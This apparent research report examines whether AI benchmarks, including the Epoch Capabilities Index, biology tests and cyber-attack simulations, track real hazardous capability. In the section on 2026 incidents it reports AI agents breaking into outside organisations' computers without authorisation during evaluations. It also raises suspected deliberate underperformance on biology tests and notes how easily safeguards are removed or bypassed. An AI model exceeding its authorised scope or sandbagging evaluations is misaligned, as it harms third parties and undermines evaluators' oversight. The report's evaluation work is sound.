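Users can also let a model attempt a task several times. If each attempt at a hacking exercise has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But an attacker who can easily check for success, for instance by seeing if a program crashes, can tolerate many failures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the rules of more than a dozen cybersecurity tests. Most count a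 single attempt, but OpenAI scores models on one set of exercises by whether they succeed within 12 attempts.

A legal threshold for training compute can't include the computation used to run a model, since nobody knows in advance how much of it users will pay for. Evaluators can at least control for it. Jo and Wilson suggest recording how much computation a model uses on each question, much as some tests for people record response times. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes cybersecurity estimates for which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limited models to 2.5 million tokens. A fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, but it can understate what a well-funded attacker could do with either.

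### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index built from test results doesn't depend on how a developer trained a model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates with a version of Ho and colleagues' method. The index includes 41 benchmarks (standard AI tests), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

No model has been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues started with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. Averaging each model's scores would have been misleading, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested only on hard ones.

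They used item response theory instead, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

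A computer program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Models scored on several tests make it possible to compare models that share no test. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test, a new model scored 50% on a hard test, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A third model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 30 points harder. Since a score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the new model is 30 points more capable than the old one.

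An error in a linking model affects every comparison that depends on it. If the third model had memorised some answers to the hard test and would otherwise have scored 12%, the true gap between the tests, and between the old and new models, would be 40 points. Using many linking models reduces this problem unless most share the same fault. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because ability is hard to estimate from scores near the floor or ceiling.

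The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, as it was for the two test editions earlier. The size of its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 describes only a model's position relative to those two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that because the index has no unit with a meaning outside the tests, it can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret. A leading score also doesn't show that a model can do any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the organisation's standard for employees.

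### What the index assumes

The formula assigns each benchmark a single difficulty that doesn't change over time. If answers leak and a benchmark becomes easier for newer models, their higher scores will therefore be counted as higher capability. A leak in one benchmark can be noticed because its scores will stop fitting with the others, but if all the benchmarks become easier at a similar rate, the problem won't show in the data, as in the earlier example where every common question leaked. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do so more aggressively. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, which keeps developers from reporting only their best results but doesn't prevent them from training for the tests.

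A capability index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it almost double the weight, even though no model had answered any new questions. An index with many mathematics benchmarks will respond most to progress in mathematics.

The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version worked. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. However, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that required understanding images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, although the code is public, so anyone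 can check the calculation.

More recent scores show the same kind of specialisation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the index counts only programming benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone worried about automated hacking might well care more about the programming scores.

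### How much do benchmarks have in common?

If one general ability accounted for almost everything a model does, a general index would also track hazardous capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested part of this idea by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. For pairs of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, first assuming that each model had one ability for both benchmarks and then assuming that it had a separate ability for each. If the second method predicts much better, the two benchmarks measure different things.

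They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by only 0.011 for reasoning benchmarks paired with knowledge benchmarks, and by 0.012 for ethics benchmarks paired with capability benchmarks. Rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) agreed more closely with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had also found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability.

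Other safety benchmarks didn't follow this pattern. As in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, tests of refusing harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from tests of answering harmless ones, and using separate abilities improved the predictions for these two kinds of test by 0.062. Desai and colleagues caution that safety tests may agree weakly because the idea of safety is so varied, rather than because the tests are bad.

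Benchmarks may rank models alike partly because of how people build them. Desai and colleagues found that two tests were more likely to rank models alike if another AI model marked the answers to both than if both were meant to measure the same thing. Agreement between tests therefore doesn't prove that they measure the same hazard.

The common factor persists across many more models. Hardy and colleagues studied thousands of models and found that a structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-back answers better than general ability alone (0.95 against 0.90, on the same measure of accuracy). They also found that larger models could improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. General ability therefore seems to explain a lot, but it could leave out the skill that makes a model dangerous.

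These studies show that familiar tests overlap in what they measure, which makes it more plausible that a general index gives some information about hazardous capability. However, none of the studies directly tested whether models could cause harm.

### The general index and cybersecurity in 2026

In 2026 a general capability index and a hazardous capability seem to have risen at different rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, so the index showed no sudden change.

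Models' performance on cybersecurity tasks improved faster than expected. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends".

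Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with an index built only from cybersecurity tests. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If task lengths double every 4.7 months, being 7 months ahead means completing tasks almost three times as long. Epoch AI's result isn't fully independent of AISI's, because the index includes some of AISI's tests. The index also mostly measures how well models exploit known weaknesses in software, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a comparable advance in finding new ones.

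The general index could hardly have shown this jump, because a model that improved only at hacking would score almost no higher on it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the five kinds of benchmark in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build its cybersecurity index.

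However, Epoch AI had no general score for the early version of Mythos Preview, so that version may have been ahead in everything, not just in hacking. Epoch AI also scales its single-subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can show a sudden jump by one model but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over several years. AISI's task lengths don't have this limitation, but they are on a different scale from the ECI, so we can't subtract one trend from the other.

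AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent a new, faster trend, and two models are too few to tell. If they are exceptions, each has a large residual in the formula that split a change in risk into movement, drift and residual. Evaluators could then keep using the general index for most models and test the exceptions separately. A faster trend would be drift, and every future model would be better at hacking than the old mapping implied for its ECI.

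### Why shared growth proves little

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate. So although models with a higher ECI were also better at hacking before 2026, that alone didn't show that ECI tracks hacking ability. The following made-up scores for four models, released a year apart, show how little such a correlation can mean.

| Year | General index | Hacking score |
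|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 128 |
| 2 | 138 | 142 |
| 3 | 148 | 152 |
| 4 | 162 | 158 |

The correlation between the general index and the hacking score is 0.94. Both follow a trend that rises by 10 points a year, from 130 to 160. But the first and last models are 2 points above the trend on the general index and 2 points below it in hacking, while the other two models show the opposite pattern. Among models of the same age, a higher general score would therefore suggest a lower hacking score. The release year alone predicts the hacking score better than the general index, with a correlation of 0.98.

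An evaluator usually wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than expected for its date, so differences from the trend matter most. One of Ho and colleagues' checks on their capability score may not show whether the score predicts these differences. They used about 60% of the models to fit a formula that predicts METR's time horizon from the score, and the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. They chose those models at random, so the held-back models came from the same period. A formula that mostly captured the shared trend could pass this check and still fail on the next model that departs from the trend.

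Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and got similar results, so the common factor doesn't only reflect newer models beating older ones. But their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones on most tests, whatever the tests measure. A stronger check would compare models with nearly the same ECI. If their hacking scores still differed widely, the index would be of little use for deciding which leading models needed the strictest safeguards, though it could still separate them from much weaker ones.

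A new model's hazardous capabilities can also change in different directions. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on the ECI when Hong tested it, and OpenAI described it as one of its two most capable releases for cybersecurity. Yet *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's safety report, notes that the model did slightly worse on one group of biology tests and a little better on harder ones. The fall may be noise, and Mowshowitz worries that the model might have underperformed deliberately. Either way, a single general score could not have shown that hacking ability rose while some biology results fell.

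## Do biology and cyber tests track the harm an AI model could help cause?

A general index can miss a jump in one dangerous skill, so evaluators also test biology and hacking directly. But several stages separate a good score on a biology test from a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Testing this risk from end to end is so hard that researchers rely on snapshots of particular stages.

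| Stage | Where evidence comes from | What one must assume to go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice tests | A model that knows the facts can solve practical problems with them |
| Practical skill | Troubleshooting, planning and hacking tests | People can get this help from the model and notice when it is wrong |
| Uplift | Trials that compare people with and without a model | The volunteers resemble the people who might attack |
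| Attempt | Records of crime and terrorism | Defences stop as large a share of attempts as before |
| Damage | Past attacks and outbreaks | Nothing more, since this is the harm itself |

No test of a model can show how many people would attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people who want to commit such attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to succeed. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive.

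If he is right, a small change in the success rate could matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack and 1 in 10,000 of them has the skill, so the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If an AI model raises that share to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 10. But if 77 volunteers used this model in a trial, there would be a 46% chance that none of them succeeded, so the trial could easily miss a hundredfold increase in risk.

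### What the biology tests contain

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed AI developers' published evaluations of biological risk and found that three tests were the most common.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz. They suggest this is because WMDP's makers wanted to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, rather than measure practical skill.

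LAB-Bench covers the work of a research assistant, such as interpreting figures, manipulating DNA sequences and designing experiments. In one part, the model has to find errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. It has 322 questions, often with images, about what went wrong in virology experiments. SecureBio, the non-profit that made the test, tried to write questions whose answers people couldn't find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

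The experts' score is low partly because of how the test is marked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) explains that each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the correct ones. Suppose every question had five statements and the test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right, while someone who was right about 90% would get 59%. Advice that is right only somewhat more often can therefore more than double the score. The difference in question scores is the relevant one for an attacker who needs five correct decisions in a row, but if the attacker can check and correct each decision, the smaller difference in accuracy per statement is more relevant.

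According to Ho and Berg, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated by June 2025, but VCT was not. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models and eight tests, found that the best score on the text-only part of VCT had risen more than fourfold and that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models in 2026 scored 55% to 61% on VCT, which leaves room to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

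However, VCT no longer offers the reassurance it once did. METR (2026) notes that companies could use biology tests to help rule out risks while models still did worse than experts. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous. This follows if an attack requires both good advice and hands-on skill. Any attack would then fail without good advice, but whether one succeeds with it would depend on the attacker's skill, which none of these tests measures.

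### Which questions still separate models

An average score can hide where progress is happening. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find out what models can do now that they couldn't do before. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separated models.

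For example, suppose a test has 70 tasks that every recent model passes, 20 that only some models pass, and 10 that none pass. An old model passes 4 of the 20, for a total of 74, and a new model passes 14, for a total of 84. The total rises by only 10 points, but the score on the 20 tasks that only some models pass rises from 20% to 70%.

Ellison and colleagues also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Some of this concentration is inevitable, because a model that already passes the easy tasks can improve only on the hard ones. The gains are still worrying because those hard tasks may be the ones that matter to an attacker. But that link is based on experts' judgement about how attacks would happen, and test scores alone can't confirm it.

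### From the screen to the laboratory

Two trials with models from about the same period show how much the apparent uplift can depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The novices could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

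In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants had no protocols and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

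The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

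The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have meant nine or ten people finishing in the AI group, rather than about five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a substantial help.

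Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, but they did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, even though slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, because the model also uses the other results, most of which favoured the AI group. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different tasks, but the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA.

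Completion rates near zero also hide partial progress, much as a test that is too hard hides the early growth of an ability. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. AI may therefore have brought more people closer to completing the tasks, even if it didn't help them finish within eight weeks.

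The result surprised most experts. Before it was out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 60 biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

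The forecast gain of 15 percentage points was too high, since a rough calculation from the trial data makes a gain of more than about 6 points unlikely. But the forecasts also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to do this work in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether the models doubled a small chance of success, which is the question in the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers.

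### Do the participants resemble attackers?

The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have analysed photographs of their experiments. A determined attacker might practise for longer or already be a trained biologist. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, points out that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice learning laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

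In other ways the participants had it easier than an attacker would. They didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials without being noticed, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. Leaving out these obstacles inflates everyone's chance of success, but it needn't inflate the uplift. If only one attacker in ten can get a laboratory, with or without AI, success becomes ten times rarer in both groups and the ratio of their success rates stays the same. If AI also helps people get a laboratory, the trial underestimates that ratio.

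### What the trial says about the tests

Hong and colleagues chose AI models that did well on biology tests, including VCT and LAB-Bench's questions about protocols and assembling DNA. Most readers would have expected models with those scores to help participants more than they did. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

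But the models also gave bad advice about things that need no manual skill. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the mistakes or asked a better question. The tests' questions use experts' language, so a good score doesn't show how a model would respond to a novice's vague question.

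*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine how much bad advice mattered. Before doing any laboratory work for the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17 and a suitable way to join them. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

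| Participants with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded at the bench. If 56 had chosen correctly, the success rate would have been only 21%, and poor manual skill would seem to be the main obstacle. If all 60 people had received correct advice and followed it, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. But a model could still have helped considerably more without any change in the participants' manual skill.

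Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely for choosing DNA pieces, but growing cells and producing a virus involve other obstacles. A trial with 2026 models would show how much the better advice helps, but none seems to have appeared yet.

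A single trial also can't show whether uplift rises with test scores. Participants could use any of the models and switch between them, so the trial gives only one data point relating score to uplift, and finding a trend takes at least two. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to validate the faster tests that developers use in between. Four new leading models came out during this trial. It cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model is simple once the participants are there. Organisers would need to keep the tasks and the kind of participants the same across trials, or a difference in results could come from the design rather than the models.

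Newer tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely without requiring a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests used tidy charts from scientific papers and could miss the ambiguity of real results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA assembly, the part of Hong and colleagues' trial where models gave so much bad advice. According to the paper, the test doesn't directly measure whether a model improves results at the bench, and its simulator can't capture all the ways materials and handling vary. The test also gives each model one fixed request, whereas a scientist could come back with a failed result and ask what to change.

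### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

Early cybersecurity tests were mostly isolated puzzles. In a typical one, the model gets access to a flawed program and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluator does part of the attacker's work by picking a target that is certain to have a flaw. In a real intrusion, the attacker has to find a way in, collect passwords, move from one machine to the next and reach something valuable.

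To test the whole sequence, AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

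When an attack has many steps, a small improvement in a model's reliability on each step can greatly increase its chance of completing the whole attack. If one failure ends the attempt, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step will complete all 32 steps 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it will do so 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice a model can often retry a failed step. But they show why scores on single puzzles can rise slowly while the ability to carry out a complete attack goes from almost nil to useful. The number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of complete attacks, for the same reason that partial progress was informative in the laboratory trial.

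The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no human defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network, but not that it can succeed against a company that monitors its network.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during cybersecurity evaluations, though nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations. These incidents provide some evidence about what happens when AI agents hack outside a simulation.

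Earlier scores had given good reason to think that leading models could successfully attack a real network. By the spring, they could complete a simulated attack from start to finish, and AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete was growing faster than it had expected.

The scores had not shown whether agents would attack a target outside the test. A hacking test measures whether a model succeeds against an assigned target, so it provides little evidence of what the model does when another route looks more promising. A model's hacking ability and its tendency to exceed its instructions can change independently. Tests also usually measure one agent at a time, but many agents working together may achieve things that a single agent can't.

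A few disclosed incidents are not enough to estimate how risk changes with the score. That would require knowing how many agents at each level of ability had a chance to break out, and how many tried and failed. The lack of reported incidents with older models could mean that they lacked the skill, never tried, or broke out without anyone noticing. The incidents also don't show how much the same models would help a human criminal, since no human attacker took part.

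### When more effort looks like a new ability

A test can only measure what the evaluator manages to get out of a model. If A is the model's score with the best available tools and methods, and G is the shortfall caused by imperfect elicitation, then the measured score is

S = A − G,

and the change between two dates is

S₁ − S₀ = (A₁ − A₀) − (G₁ − G₀).

A score can therefore rise because the model is more capable or because the evaluator is better at using it. For example, when AISI raised the token limit on its simulated network from 10 million to 100 million, Claude Opus 4.6's average rose from 9.8 steps to about 16. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 with the higher limit. Someone who compared 22 with 9.8 would credit the new model with a gain of about 12 steps, but about half of that gain came from letting a model work for longer.

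Evaluators can separate the effect of new tools from the effect of a new model by rerunning the old model with the new tools. Suppose the old model scores 40 with the old tools and 52 with the new ones, and the new model scores 58 with the new tools. Of the 18-point rise, 12 points came from the tools and 6 from the model. As with movement and drift, the split can depend on which change is counted first. If the new model would have scored 50 with the old tools, counting the model first would attribute 10 points to the model and 8 to the tools.

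Refusals can widen the gap between a model's ability and its score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on SecureBio's index of biology tests because their developers have added safeguards. Suppose an older model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while a newer one answers 60 and gets 45 right. The score falls from 50% to 45%, but the newer model is right 75% of the time when it answers. The refused questions may have been harder than the rest, so 75% could overstate its ability, but 45% almost certainly understates it. Deliberate underperformance would also lower a model's score and would be harder to spot.

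Whether refusals should count depends on who could get around them. RAND's researchers found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was cheap and easy. For those models, the score without refusals better indicates what an attacker could obtain. For a model that users can reach only through its developer's service, safeguards may provide protection. But 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

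A model's test score also doesn't show how well people can use the model. On VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times. Part of this difference is because the novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues found that even those models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. METR warns that a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it.

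The gap that matters for risk is the attacker's, and it can shrink after a model's release. People learn to ask better questions, and other developers build tools that make the model more useful. A model that scored 40 at release could then help someone do what previously required a model that scored 50, even though its weights and official score haven't changed. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

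### Why the link is shorter in cyber

Biology tests take place on a screen, but causing biological harm takes physical work. A person has to understand the model's advice, obtain materials and do delicate work by hand, and each attempt can take days or weeks. In hacking, the model can do the work itself. The commands it runs in a simulated network are often the same ones it would run in a real one, so practical skill and execution are nearly the same stage. If a criminal only has to choose a target and start the model, their own skill matters much less.

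A failed attempt is also less of a setback in hacking. It usually takes only seconds to see whether a command worked, and an attacker can run many attempts at once. Repeated attempts may help less against a defended network, because the first failure might alert the defenders. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants could also try as often as they liked, but about 94% hadn't completed the core tasks after eight weeks.

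Although the link from cyber scores to harm is shorter, the risk that a given score indicates can still change. It can fall as companies repair flaws and improve their defences, sometimes with the help of the same models, or rise if attackers find better tools first. But intrusions happen often enough for evaluators to notice such changes, whereas the final stages of the biological chain have produced almost no cases to learn from.

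## How can a proxy be checked and used when the harm is rarely observed?

The most direct way to check a proxy is to record the score, wait, and count how often the harm follows. When the harm is rare, this takes very many cases. Suppose a bank makes 300 loans and none of them defaults. If the true default rate were p, the chance of no defaults would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the bank can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, seeing no events in n cases leaves open any rate up to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

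Detecting a change in a rare event is harder still. Suppose the bank suspects that loans with a certain score now default at a rate of 0.2% a year, up from 0.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of loans it needs from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 23,500.

Of the 23,500 loans in each period, only about 24 would default in the earlier period and 47 in the later one. Distinguishing a 1% default rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 loans per period, a tenth as many, because the evidence comes from the defaults rather than the repaid loans. A large lender has 23,500 loans, though perhaps not at every score.

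An AI evaluator has to count years instead of loans. After T years with no attack, the underlying rate could still be as high as 3/T a year. If a model has been available for one year and nobody has used it in a biological attack, that record alone can't exclude an average of three such attacks a year. If investigators would recognise the model's part in only one attack in five, the record can't exclude an average of 15 a year. And if an attack takes two years to prepare, the first two years without one provide no evidence about the rate.

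Evaluators therefore have to look for other evidence, and each kind depends on an assumption that a direct count would not need.

### Nearer outcomes and past experiments

One option is to check the proxy against an outcome that occurs sooner or more often than the harm. A bank can check its estimates of lifetime risk against missed payments in the first year, and an evaluator can check a written biology test against a laboratory trial. This tests whether the proxy tracks the substitute outcome, but people using the proxy must still assume that the relationship between that outcome and the harm has not changed.

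Technology companies have the most practice at checking and using proxies, because they run hundreds of randomised experiments and can see the results of each. They want to know whether a change will keep people using the product, but that outcome responds slowly and varies a lot by chance. So they combine faster measurements into a proxy, such as whether people were satisfied with a video they chose from the home page.

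In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) built such a proxy for a large recommendation system. They chose its weights using about 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 from the following six months. The long-term outcome was the number of daily users in the last week of a 30-day experiment. When that outcome clearly changed, the proxy detected a change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for an early reading of the outcome itself. The proxy never pointed clearly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and it did so less than 1% of the time in the team's other analyses.

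That low error rate covers only experiments with clear results. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, offer a measure that covers all of them. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured change and the true change in the long-term outcome, which works out as

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true changes in the proxy and in the outcome, signal is the variance of the proxy's true changes across experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy's change in one experiment.

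The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that in a small experiment, proxy A has a ρ of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, so its quality is 0.9/√9 = 0.30. Proxy B has a ρ of only 0.5 but a ratio of 0.56, so its quality is 0.40. An experiment with 100 times as many users divides both ratios by 100, which raises A's quality to 0.87 and B's to 0.50. An evaluator with a 40-question test may likewise do better with a less noisy measure, even if it is less closely related to the risk.

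Across 307 experiments, the best combination Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a quality of about 0.30. If changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as they assume, the proxy and the true outcome move in the same direction with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π, or 60%. This is compatible with Zito and colleagues' result, because most product changes do very little, and the direction of a tiny measured change is mostly noise. But someone watching a risk may care about small changes that add up to a slow rise, which a proxy can show poorly even if it is excellent at catching large jumps.

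Tripuraneni and colleagues also warn that raw correlations between a proxy and an outcome across experiments can be too high. The same users supply both measurements, so a chance difference between two groups of users affects both. In a simulated example, the true changes had a correlation of 0.2, while the errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. An analyst would then see a correlation of (0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2)/3, or 0.53. An evaluator who runs two tests on the same models with the same prompts and tools may overestimate how well the tests agree in the same way.

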